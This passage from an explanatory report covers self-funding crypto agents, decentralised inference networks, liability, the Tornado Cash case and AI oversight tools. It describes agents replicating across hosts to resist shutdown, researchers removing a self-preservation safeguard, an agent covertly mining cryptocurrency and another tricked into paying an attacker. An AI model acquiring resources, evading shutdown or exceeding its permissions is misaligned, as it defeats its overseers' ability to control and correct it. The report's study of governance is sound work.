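The court order is only a legal safeguard, because a manager who holds the whole opening key could name anyone without one, and so could a thief who stole the key. Designers can reduce this risk by dividing the key among five organisations and requiring any three to cooperate. If each organisation had an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance that thieves could open identities would fall from 5% with one manager to about 0.12%. The risks are less independent when all five are in the same country and receive the same government order. Requiring organisations in several countries to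 agree would offer more protection, but it would slow the response to an emergency like the one police allege in Tumbler Ridge.

The table compares what the designs can do once somebody has noticed abuse.

| Design | Can it exclude the user? | Can it help an investigation? | Can it impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stake | Not by itself, as the user can deposit again | No | Yes, if the contract can find the deposit |
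| Revocable anonymous credential | Yes, until the user gets a new one | Not into earlier requests | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, unless the user borrows or buys another | It can link requests if the pseudonym stays the same, but gives no name | No |
| Limit per hidden person | No, it only slows them down | No | Only for exceeding the limit, if a deposit backs it |
| Identity escrow | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a court |
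| Pre-agreed model as judge | Only if the system has a way to ban | No | Yes, if a stake backs it |

Escrow allows a prompt to be traced to a person, so advocates of anonymous payment have good reason to dislike it. But a provider can also try to identify people from their writing, without asking a court or a group manager. In one example from Pham and colleagues, their attack linked two conversations that the same user had five months apart, among more than 40,000 others. Such matching can identify the wrong person. A signature under an escrow system would at least identify the right credential, although the police would still have to find out whether its owner had lent it, sold it or had it stolen.

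## What changes when the paying customer is an AI agent?

An AI agent can pay for inference, but deposits, bans and court orders rely on there being a person behind the payments, with money to lose or a name to uncover. Usually the agent spends its owner's money on tasks for its owner. A few projects have built agents that are meant to earn enough to cover their own running costs, so that they could continue even if the owner lost interest.

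### A wallet needs no name

A cryptocurrency wallet is little more than a secret key. A program can generate the key in a fraction of a second and calculate a public address from it, and anybody can send money to that address. The program can then spend the money on inference, for instance through x402, and use each answer to choose its next step, which may be another purchase or an attempt to earn more money.

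Banks make this much harder. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint because they must identify their customers and can halt payments or freeze accounts. Visa and Mastercard have products that let agents shop, but the agent buys on behalf of a consumer whose bank knows their identity.

A cryptocurrency wallet is often linked to a person too, since most owners buy an agent's first coins on an exchange that checks their identity. An agent that received all its coins from strangers would have no such purchase in its history.

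Agent wallets are now ordinary commercial products. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) covered Coinbase's version in June, and *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (EconoTimes) reported in November that agents could receive, transfer and spend funds on Base, a network built on Ethereum. OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent*), so an agent that holds some can already buy answers from many models.

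### Spore.fun

Advocates want agents to cover their own running costs. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a future in which agents pay for computing, and even electricity, with cryptocurrency earned from their services. The best-studied attempt is Spore.fun, which a team at the TEE company Phala launched on 25 December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild* (2025), Hu and Rong collected four months of the first agent's posts, traced its payments and interviewed two of the developers.

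Each Spore.fun agent first issues a memecoin, a token that people buy mainly to speculate, and promotes it on X. It uses the proceeds to rent computing time in Phala's TEEs. If the token's total market value reaches $500,000, the software creates a successor with slightly different settings, such as how often it posts. An agent that doesn't reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, shuts itself down.

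The first agent had two successors, named Adam and Eve, and later generations had six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, all 13 had stopped running. The original was still running, with a token worth $1.1 million on paper and $114,072 in its wallet. The wallet balance is the better measure of what it could spend, because selling a large share of the tokens would have lowered their price.

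This money came from speculation, not from useful work. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that one project accounted for about 90% of the combined market value of 13 agent-related projects with listed tokens, and that most tokens tied to particular applications were worth less than $1 million.

The developers intervened repeatedly, although Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". Traders and bots known as snipers ruined the early launches by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared. The developers first spread the money across seven possible tokens, and later had the software abandon any launch that attracted suspicious buying. They also kept a kill switch for every agent.

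### Claims and results in 2026

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, which he called "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human" (quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*). Its wallet held 42.17 USDC when Blockworks' *Thursday links* covered it. Wen's company also sells servers and inference for stablecoins through Conway Cloud, which requires no account or identity check. Bankless cautioned that nobody had yet verified whether it worked at any meaningful scale.

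TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands of agents were running and drained $1,000 server credits within minutes. Fast spending is weak evidence that the agents earned anything. Buterin's reply to Wen began, "Bro, this is wrong." He wants Ethereum to provide guardrails for AI instead of helping agents escape supervision.

An experiment in Japan provides much better evidence. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents had a starting balance of $600 and were supposed to earn more before it ran out. None broke even, so on 9 May the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami, which was the first income any of the agents had earned on its own.

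Here too, people did a lot of work for the agents, including opening accounts, repairing failures, and adding software the agents asked for. Many websites required a phone number or a test to prove that the user was human. The researchers also removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and described the agents as "artificial life". The agents became more active without prompting afterwards, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the new wording from the effects of their other changes.

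### A daily budget

Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-funding only if its expected income at least equals the cost of inference, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. The software running the first agents in OpenLife woke them every five minutes, which cost a few cents each time even when they had nothing to do. At 3 cents, that comes to $8.64 a day.

Suppose an agent reads 20 million tokens a day and writes 1 million. Agents read far more than they write because they reread their instructions and notes at every step. At Darkbloom's prices for Gemma 4 26B, inference would cost 20 × $0.03 + $0.165, or about 77 cents a day. A small rented server might add 20 cents. A stronger model at 20 times the price would bring the total to $15.50, close to the OpenLife allowance. Qu and colleagues also cite a reported cost of about $1 an hour for agents using MiniMax M2.5, or $24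 a day if they run continuously.

| Agent | Cost per day | How long $600 lasts | Sales of a $5 book needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | $0.97 | About 620 days | One every five days |
| Model at 20 times the price | $15.50 | About 39 days | Three a day |
| MiniMax M2.5, running nonstop | $24.00 | 25 days | Five a day |

The agent sami earned about 6 cents a day over its first 85 days, not enough to pay for even the small model. Another agent's builder says it published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to cover the cost in any row of the table, but one week doesn't show that the agent could keep earning that much.

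A windfall could cover an agent's costs for years. At $15.50 a day, the $114,072 in the Spore.fun wallet would last about 20 years. Another agent, Terminal of Truths, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin, which would last nearly nine years at the same rate. For now, an agent's best chance of covering its own costs is probably a gift or a speculative craze, and it can't rely on either.

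Paid work could become a more realistic way for AI agents to earn money as models improve. Suppose a freelance job pays $100 and each attempt costs an agent $5. The agent needs to succeed more than 5% of the time to make a profit. In a 2025 benchmark that Qu and colleagues cite, the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. At that rate, the agent would lose an average of $2.50 per attempt, whereas at 20% it would make $15. Models have improved considerably since that benchmark, so its success rate is now a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

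Other barriers may take longer to overcome. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake. An agent that rewrites its own instructions can also break things that used to work. Masumori and colleagues found that models good at solving assigned problems were much worse at finding problems worth solving for their own upkeep. Their agents ran on models from earlier in 2026, so newer models might do better.

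Qu and colleagues accept that earning a living is hard for an agent, but argue that it needs to be profitable only in one narrow trade, or only some of the time. They also worry that an agent told to maximise its income may drift towards fraud if fraud pays better than honest work, although safety training can make this less likely.

### New ways to cause harm

Marino and Juels imagine an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes. In their example, the agent starts a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. They use this to explain three dangers, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

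Autonomy means no bank can stop or reverse the payments, and the contract may keep taking victims' money after the agent itself has stopped. Anonymity makes it hard to tell whose agent wrote the contract, or whether an agent was involved at all. Automaticity means a contract can pay people as soon as they meet its conditions, so strangers might do harmful work for an agent without having to trust it, or even knowing it is software.

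Real incidents support some of this. An agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 and instead sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 in cryptocurrency. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The first two cases are good evidence that irreversible payments make mistakes expensive. The third suggests that withholding a wallet may not be enough to keep an agent away from cryptocurrency. But none of the three involved an agent that authorities tried and failed to stop.

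Marino and Juels argue that agents can operate in large numbers, make errors and pursue intermediate goals, such as acquiring money, that their owners never intended. This is their answer to the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes committed by a new kind of user. They concede that the controls are stronger than their argument might suggest. Exchanges check identities, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and the public ledger sometimes exposes people who thought they were anonymous.

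Evaluators already test whether AI models can acquire money and other resources without help, partly because an agent would need them to pay for copies of itself.

### Can anyone switch it off?

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that some agents could have "no kill switch". Such an agent would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a decentralised network, hold its own money and follow rules stored in an unchangeable smart contract. Cutting off funding would no longer stop it, because it would pay its own bills. They call this an incapacitation gap, in which even a known owner can't stop the system. They compare it with Tornado Cash, a service for disguising cryptocurrency payments that kept operating after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison.

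But Tornado Cash is a smart contract. The computers that maintain Ethereum run it routinely, and its users pay the fees. A large language model needs far more computing power than a blockchain can provide, so an agent depends on somebody's graphics chip for every decision. A TEE can stop the chip's owner from reading the agent's secret key, but the owner can still switch the chip off.

| What the agent needs | Who controls it? | Could the agent replace it? |
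|---|---|---|
| Someone to run the model | Node operators, gateways or an AI company | Yes, if another seller accepts its payment |
| A computer for its program and memory | The hosting company or node operator | Yes, if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Model files | The developer of a closed model; anyone with a copy of an open one | Easily, if the model is open-weight |
| Income | Customers, donors or token buyers | Only if other people want to pay |
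| Money it can spend | The issuer, for a stablecoin; nobody, for ETH | Yes, by holding several currencies |
| Accounts on X and other sites | The companies that run them | With difficulty, especially if they require a phone number |
| Repairs | Usually its developers | Only if it can fix itself |

An agent can protect itself against the loss of one machine by starting copies on others. Qu and colleagues calculate that a family of agents survives if new copies start faster than people shut old ones down. Ten copies at $15.50 a day each would cost $155 a day. A dormant backup would be much cheaper, but another program would have to detect that the original had stopped and start the backup. The OpenLife agents designed a system for this, in which the other agents must agree that an agent's host has failed before an encrypted copy can move.

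An agent with plenty of money, an open-weight model and several hosts could be hard for any one company to stop. Stopping it might take cooperation between hosts, gateways and stablecoin issuers in different countries. That is a serious problem, but the agent could still be stopped, and no agent described here has come close to being that independent. Spore.fun's developers could shut down any of its agents, and OpenLife's agents would have run out of money without their allowance.

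Developers may also prefer to stay involved. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their creator or pay the creator part of their profits, because this gives people a reason to build them. A shared wallet lets the creator withdraw the agent's money, and investigators can trace regular payments from the agent to its creator.

### Small payments, with a limit

Most people who give an agent a wallet have more modest plans. The person with the lump in the neck might want an agent to buy one medical article for 20 cents without opening an account or subscribing. Card fees make such small sales impractical, and approving each purchase by hand would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

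In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin suggests letting an agent spend up to $100 a day and requiring human confirmation for anything more. With that limit, Lobstar Wilde could still have sent its intended $100 tip, but the $450,000 transfer would have needed a person's approval. An attacker who hijacked AIxbt would have needed 1,000 days to steal $100,000. A theft that nobody noticed for a month could still cost $3,000.

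Buterin also recommends limiting the number of transactions and the data attached to them, because a hijacked agent could publish its owner's private information on the blockchain while spending almost nothing. People can approve a bad payment out of habit, so Marino and Juels want research into how agents might deceive them into approving one. A cap helps by reducing the number of payments a person has to check.

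The wallet software has to enforce the spending limit, because an agent manipulated by a malicious web page may ignore a limit written in its instructions. An owner who wants a safe shopping assistant has good reason to use such a wallet, but someone who wants to release an agent that nobody can control can choose a wallet without a limit.

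## Who is responsible when no single company runs the service?

If ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer, a regulator can contact OpenAI, which has the money to pay a fine and the power to change its product. Hu and Rong argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that every major framework for governing AI assumes such an organisation exists, and that decentralisation can remove it.

### Six layers and two gaps

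Hu and Rong divide an AI system into six layers, each of which can belong to one company or be spread among many people. The first two are the model's weights and the training that produces them. Training usually takes a large data centre, but Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on a worldwide network that anyone could join. The compute layer is the machines that run the model. The harness is the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and safety limits. Anyone can copy an open-source harness and change it within hours. The last two layers are identity (whether anyone can tell who is behind the system) and ownership (who has the power to change or stop it).

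Decentralising these layers can cause two separate failures. In an accountability gap, nobody can identify a responsible person, though police could still unplug an anonymous operator's machine if they found it. In an incapacitation gap, the responsible person is known but can't change or stop the system, as when the developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies.

Philosophers have long discussed the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to divide the blame. Hu and Rong consider the accountability gap more radical because, in the extreme case, no person is responsible.

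They conclude that either gap is enough to defeat ordinary regulation, even if no layer is fully decentralised. This seems too strong, because a gap around one person matters much less if someone else is within reach and can stop the harm. Their main example is also weaker than they suggest. They write that even the people who deployed Spore.fun's self-funding agents cannot shut them down, but the developers kept a kill switch.

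### One phishing email

Suppose a fraudster wants an email that appears to come from a bank. They send the request to a gateway, which is a registered company with a website. The gateway passes it to a node whose operator has given only a wallet address. The node runs an open-weight model that a hobbyist has retrained (fine-tuned) to stop refusing such requests. One of the bank's customers believes the email and loses $20,000.

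| Actor | What did they know? | What could they have prevented? | What can they stop now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That some people would misuse the model | This use of the model, but only by keeping the weights closed | Only the release of future models |
| Fine-tuner | That the model would no longer refuse | The release of this version | Their own download page, but not existing copies |
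| Node operator | Which model they ran, and the prompt if they looked | This answer, by adding a filter or choosing another model | Their own machine |
| Gateway | The customer's account, and usually the prompt | This answer, by checking prompts or not listing the model | The customer's account, and its own traffic to the node |
| Protocol author | How the network chooses and pays nodes | Perhaps the node's participation, by designing a way to exclude nodes | Future versions, if operators install them |
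| Token holder | Probably nothing | Very little, unless they own a large share | Whatever a vote can change |
| User | The whole plan | The fraud | Their own part in it |

The developer is in an incapacitation gap because it cannot switch off the machine running the model. The node operator could do so in seconds, but is in an accountability gap because nobody knows whom to ask. The gateway is in neither gap, since it can close the fraudster's account today and stop sending requests to the node.

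Hu and Rong would probably reply that the fraudster will go elsewhere. They argue that a decentralised alternative only has to exist and keep getting cheaper, because people can move to it when they come under pressure. The fraudster could try another gateway, or a network like MeshLLM, which has no gateway. On such a network, only the node operator and the fraudster could stop the next email, and if the node used a TEE, the operator couldn't read the request. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many people would move.

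Some token holders may have real power over a network. Hu and Rong cite research showing that few holders vote and wealthy ones dominate. If only 30% of a network's tokens took part in a vote, someone who owned 16% of all the tokens would decide the result alone. It would be reasonable to ask more of that person than of someone who bought $50 worth of tokens.

The gateway also risks being blamed for everything because it is the only party with an address. Hu and Rong mention the "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human can take the blame for a machine they barely controlled. Some blame seems fair here, since the gateway chose to list a model without refusals and could read the prompt. It would be much less fair if the prompt had passed through the gateway encrypted and the node had promised a different model.

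### What the AI laws cover

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The person with the lump in the neck therefore has no duties under the Act. Someone who runs scams for a living probably can't rely on this exception, though fraud is a crime regardless of the Act.

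The model's developer is a provider, even if it gives the model away. It doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documents if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The strongest open models are therefore likely to have the full set of duties, including assessing and reducing such risks, though these duties wouldn't enable the developer to recall the copy on the node.

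The hobbyist probably has no duties as a model provider, because removing refusals takes far too little computing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

If the gateway offers a chatbot under its own name, it is a provider of an AI system and must, for instance, make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. If it only passes requests to other companies' models, its role is harder to classify. The node operator's role is also hard to classify, because it is unclear whether someone who runs a model for strangers is "using" it. The protocol's author and the token holders have no obvious place in the Act. Hu and Rong add that the Act's open-source exemptions assume an identifiable provider and don't mention developers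 who use pseudonyms.

American state laws apply to even fewer of the seven. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

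Only the model's developer could fall under these laws, and the main duties apply only if its revenue is above the threshold. Chutes mostly runs models that others have trained, and the revenue it claimed for 90 days would come to about $5.3 million a year, roughly 1% of the threshold. The laws are also meant for much larger harms than a $20,000 fraud. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

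### Who pays the victim?

Fraud is a crime whichever model wrote the email. The police can start with the account that received the $20,000, and can use a court order to request the gateway's records. The fraudster is the easiest of the seven to hold legally responsible, but may be hard to find or may have already spent the money, so a victim's lawyer will look for somebody else to sue.

American courts are reluctant to hold a general service liable for a stranger's crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it had used their ordinary services. A gateway that serves everyone alike could make the same argument. That argument would be weaker if the gateway had kept serving the fraudster after the bank complained, or had advertised a model for writing phishing emails.

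Sometimes the victim is the user. Suppose a node operator secretly runs a smaller model than promised, and its answer reassures the person with the lump, who then waits six months to see a doctor. The delay makes the illness worse, but nobody knows who the operator is. The user could try suing the gateway for not providing the model it sold, though the gateway's terms of service may limit what it owes.

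The EU's revised Product Liability Directive might help this user. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect the hobbyist but not a gateway that charges for access. Courts have not yet decided whether bad medical advice from a general chatbot makes it defective.

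### What happened to Tornado Cash

Governments have already tried to stop software that nobody could switch off. One example is Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH, into a smart contract and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which one. Middlemen called relayers usually submit the withdrawal for a fee, because a new address has no money to pay for the transaction.

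The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that the Treasury alleged the mixer had helped launder over $7 billion since 2019. This figure is almost certainly too high. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, gives quarterly totals in *Tornado Cash is coming back?* (2026) that add up to about $7.4 billion for all deposits on Ethereum up to the end of June 2022. A Dutch court later put the criminal money at $2.2 billion, about 30% of that total.

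The contracts kept running, but most people stopped using them. Cristodaro and colleagues found that activity fell by more than 90% within a month on each of the three blockchains they studied. Bitquery attributes the drop to the sanctions' effect on the people around the code. Three of the largest relayers stopped within days, and seven of the ten largest never returned.

Hu and Rong are right that sanctions and imprisonment "had no causal purchase on the running code", but regulators care more about how much people use the code, and use fell. Hu and Rong attribute the fall to intermediaries obeying the sanctions. If that is correct, getting intermediaries to comply achieved most of what switching off the code would have.

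Even so, the sanctions didn't drive everyone away. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a lasting drop in transactions and in the diversity of users, but net flows into most of the pools recovered to at least their earlier level. We also can't tell from deposit counts how many of the people who left were criminals, and cautious, law-abiding users may well have left first.

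The sanctions ended after a group of users sued. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the Treasury could block only property, and that contracts nobody can own, control or change are not property. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but the appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the court distinguished these contracts from ones that somebody can change, and did not decide whether the Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash as an entity.

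The U.S. Department of the Treasury told a Texas court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It left Roman Semenov, one of the founders, on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025).

Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear recovery by June 2025, whereas Bitquery found that deposits on Ethereum rose by 69% in April, the first full month after the delisting. Both can be right, because deposits rose from a very low level. Ethereum had about 77 deposits a day in the first half of 2025, compared with about 247 in the spring of 2022, so the rise would be hard to see on a chart of the whole period.

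The mixer has clearly recovered. July 2026 was its busiest month ever, with 11,419 deposits, although nearly two-thirds were of the smallest size and made up only 0.6% of the money deposited. It has about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions, and its 20 largest relayers handle 81% of withdrawals, up from 60%. Its users certainly include criminals. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) reports that one hacker moved $44 million through the mixer in under two hours on 23 July.

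### The founders in court

Two other founders have been convicted for their part in the mixer. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Pertsev argued that users were responsible for any abuse and that the design made it impossible to prevent. The court answered that the founders had chosen the design, and that if Pertsev had wanted a way to act against abuse, "he should have built it in" (Rechtspraak, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, 2024). Pertsev had also taken part in chats about stolen money entering the mixer and kept developing it.

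This reasoning would worry the author of an inference protocol. leyten, for example, rules out a content filter in Shard on principle, so a court could say that leyten chose not to be able to intervene. But the Dutch court also relied on the purpose of Tornado Cash, which it called a tool that "suits criminal use" and not a legitimate one that criminals had abused. A court would be much less likely to say this about a general inference network, because language models have so many ordinary uses. A network marketed as a way to write malware would be at more risk.

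Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that the judgment treats the code itself as a criminal. In *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), from the DeFi Education Fund, a group that campaigns for decentralised finance, she asks whether the developer of an email service should answer for a phishing email, and whether someone who can't change a program should be responsible forever for what others do with it. The second question seems harder to answer, because a developer may have no way to stop contributing to the harm. A court could still punish the developer for choosing to release a program that can't be changed, if the abuse was foreseeable at the time.

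Another dispute in the appeal is about the website people used to access the mixer. The founders could change the site but not the contracts, and users could bypass it. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025), an attendee's account of a preliminary hearing, reports that the defence challenged the evidence that most transactions came through the site. That evidence covered one relayer for one week and contained just 123 records. A similar argument could arise over a gateway, since a company bears more responsibility if most of the abuse passed through its website than if the abusers went straight to the nodes.

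Pertsev left pretrial detention in early 2025 to prepare the appeal. As of Dutch Blockchain Week in 2026, the court had not announced a date for the hearing, and the moderator of a panel there hoped it would be held in 2027.

In the United States, a jury convicted Tornado Cash cofounder Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try those again. The Record's *Tornado Cash cofounder dodges money laundering conviction, found guilty of lesser charge* reports that Storm faces up to five years in prison. Morris, who covered the trial for The Rage, reports that the judge refused to jail Storm immediately after the verdict because there were many possible grounds for an appeal. Storm and the defence lawyers said they would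 appeal.

### Where inference is different

The comparison with Tornado Cash works best for model weights. Convicting the developer of an open-weight model would not delete the existing copies, just as convicting Pertsev did not stop the contracts. The comparison also works for gateways, which, like Tornado Cash's relayers and website, make the service convenient and have operators whom penalties could hurt.

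It works much less well for nodes, because an inference network, like a self-funding agent, depends on machines whose owners can switch them off. The Fifth Circuit's objection to the vending machine also does not apply, since a graphics chip has an owner and is plainly property.

A node is also harder to replace than a relayer. Bitquery still counted 1,957 relayers on Ethereum while sanctions were in force, down from 3,114 before. A relayer mostly needs software and a little ETH, but a node that runs a trillion-parameter model by itself needs about 500 GB of memory, even at 4 bits per parameter. If a government pressed the operators of such nodes as hard as it pressed the relayers, fewer people could take their place.

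The kind of pressure that drove users away from Tornado Cash would have little effect on a small model running on a laptop. A mixer hides each user among the others, so every user who left made Tornado Cash less useful for those who stayed. The model works equally well if nobody else uses it, and it needs no relayer, gateway or node. Anonymous payment systems like zkAPI are closer to Tornado Cash, because they also need many users to hide each one.

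### Rules on the payment side

The anonymous node operator in the phishing case may be easier to find through money than through the network. The operator has to pay for electricity, and electricity companies rarely accept a network's own token, so the operator will probably sell some tokens on an exchange. Exchanges in the United States and the EU have to check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions, so investigators could get a name with a court order. The operator could avoid this by using a mixer or selling the tokens privately, but would have to do so for every sale.

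A seller of inference may have similar duties if it moves other people's money. A gateway that accepts USDC for its own service is normally just a merchant. A business that takes money from one person and passes it to another may be a money transmitter, which in the United States has to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and usually needs state licences. FinCEN's 2019 guidance distinguishes people who only supply anonymising software from those who run an anonymising service. Storm's conviction shows that it is risky to assume a project counts as only supplying software. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises developers and operators of mixers and exchanges to ask a lawyer whether they need a licence.

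The same question could arise for private AI credits. A vault that pays out only to companies that supply inference looks like a prepaid card for one kind of service. But it also works as a mixer, whatever its designers intended, if users can withdraw unspent money to any new address without showing which deposit it came from.

US rules on private wallets are now less likely to tighten. On 5 October 2026, four days after zkAPI opened, FinCEN (2026) withdrew two proposals. One would have made financial institutions keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions with "unhosted" wallets, which users control themselves. The other would have imposed a special measure on cryptocurrency mixing. FinCEN cited the administration's deregulatory agenda as one reason. Existing identity checks at exchanges remain in place.

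By contrast, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will ban exchanges and other crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts, starting on 10 July 2027. The ban also covers accounts that make transactions harder to trace, including through coins designed for anonymity. It doesn't cover wallets that people run themselves, so someone in Paris could still buy USDC on an exchange, move it to their own wallet and deposit it in a vault for private AI credits.

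## Which forms of oversight could still reach these systems?

Large AI companies have many tools for overseeing how people use their models, but most stop working when the user or a stranger owns the machine running the model. In the September 2026 study *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviewed twenty such tools, of which six monitor use, seven let others verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated how ready each one was, mainly from documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May.

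| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the underlying technology in production | 15 | Usage records, identified accounts, output filters, rate limits, suspension |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration | 2 | Attestation that a model ran in a TEE |
| Requires R&D | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference |
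| Speculative | Only a concept exists | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

The top rating means the technology is in commercial use, not that a regulator could rely on it. The rating for TEEs already looks too cautious. Small sellers such as NEAR AI, which Ansari didn't assess, now offer attested inference, and OpenAI began testing its own version in November.

Ansari then rated each tool against twelve kinds of adversary: model developers, companies that run models (deployers), users and fine-tuners, each with low, medium or state-level resources. Thirteen of the twenty tools were adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and three against state-level users. Against a state that runs models on its own machines, seventeen were inadequate and the other three helped partially. The readiness ratings therefore hold only if the company running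 the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. A fine-tuner can train away a model's refusals, but a hosting company's separate filter, rate limits and power to suspend accounts can still work.

Decentralised networks weaken several oversight tools. If a request is split among nodes in different countries, a licence or geographical limit in one country covers only part of the work. Many small deployments can also add up to as much computing power as one large data centre without any of them being big enough to notice. A network still has an identity that someone can monitor, but a model on a consumer's own machine, Ansari writes, has "no shared monitoring substrate at all", and the only fallback is to control the hardware.

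These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness of seven tools, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The agreement score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, or 0.53 under a stricter way of counting disagreements. Nobody checked the ratings against adversaries, so the difference between thirteen tools and six is weak evidence. The pattern is much more believable, because whoever controls a machine can usually switch off a filter running on it.

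### Before the weights are released

The earliest chance to intervene is before a developer publishes the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people download that model more than three million times a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

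Trained refusals give limited protection, because people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it, is more promising. Researchers have used this method to greatly reduce models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. However, another team found that filtering had not worked on gpt-oss.

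Filtering training data seems to work best when developers leave out a whole field of science. It does little to make a model less toxic or more inclined to refuse. It is unclear how well it could work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved technical problems. Some concern training methods that make a model harder to alter, and others concern tests in which evaluators try to retrain a model before its release, as a criminal might later. Developers could also release a model in stages, giving limited access first and changing their plans if they see unexpected uses.

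Unlike the other controls on how people run models, this one can work on a laptop without its owner's cooperation, and nobody has to read the prompts. It disadvantages legitimate users, since a model with little information about virology is less useful to a vaccine laboratory. Staged release also favours whoever gets early access.

Someone could retrain a filtered model to restore the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and aim only to make it burdensome. Defenders of filtering can add that a person with the data and skill to teach a model virology needs its help less than a beginner does. This is a good argument about someone working alone, but it is weaker if one expert publishes a retrained model, because every beginner can then download it.

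A developer could also forbid dangerous uses in the model's licence, but Sokhansanj doubts that courts would enforce such terms. Licences usually rest on copyright, and weights may not qualify for it because no human wrote them.

### At the chip

A chip could keep count of its own calculations and stop when it reached a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes three designs:

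- About 10,000 tiny security blocks, spread across the chip, each hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. The chip then needs a new signed licence to continue. The blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an Nvidia H100.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but a single failure could defeat it.
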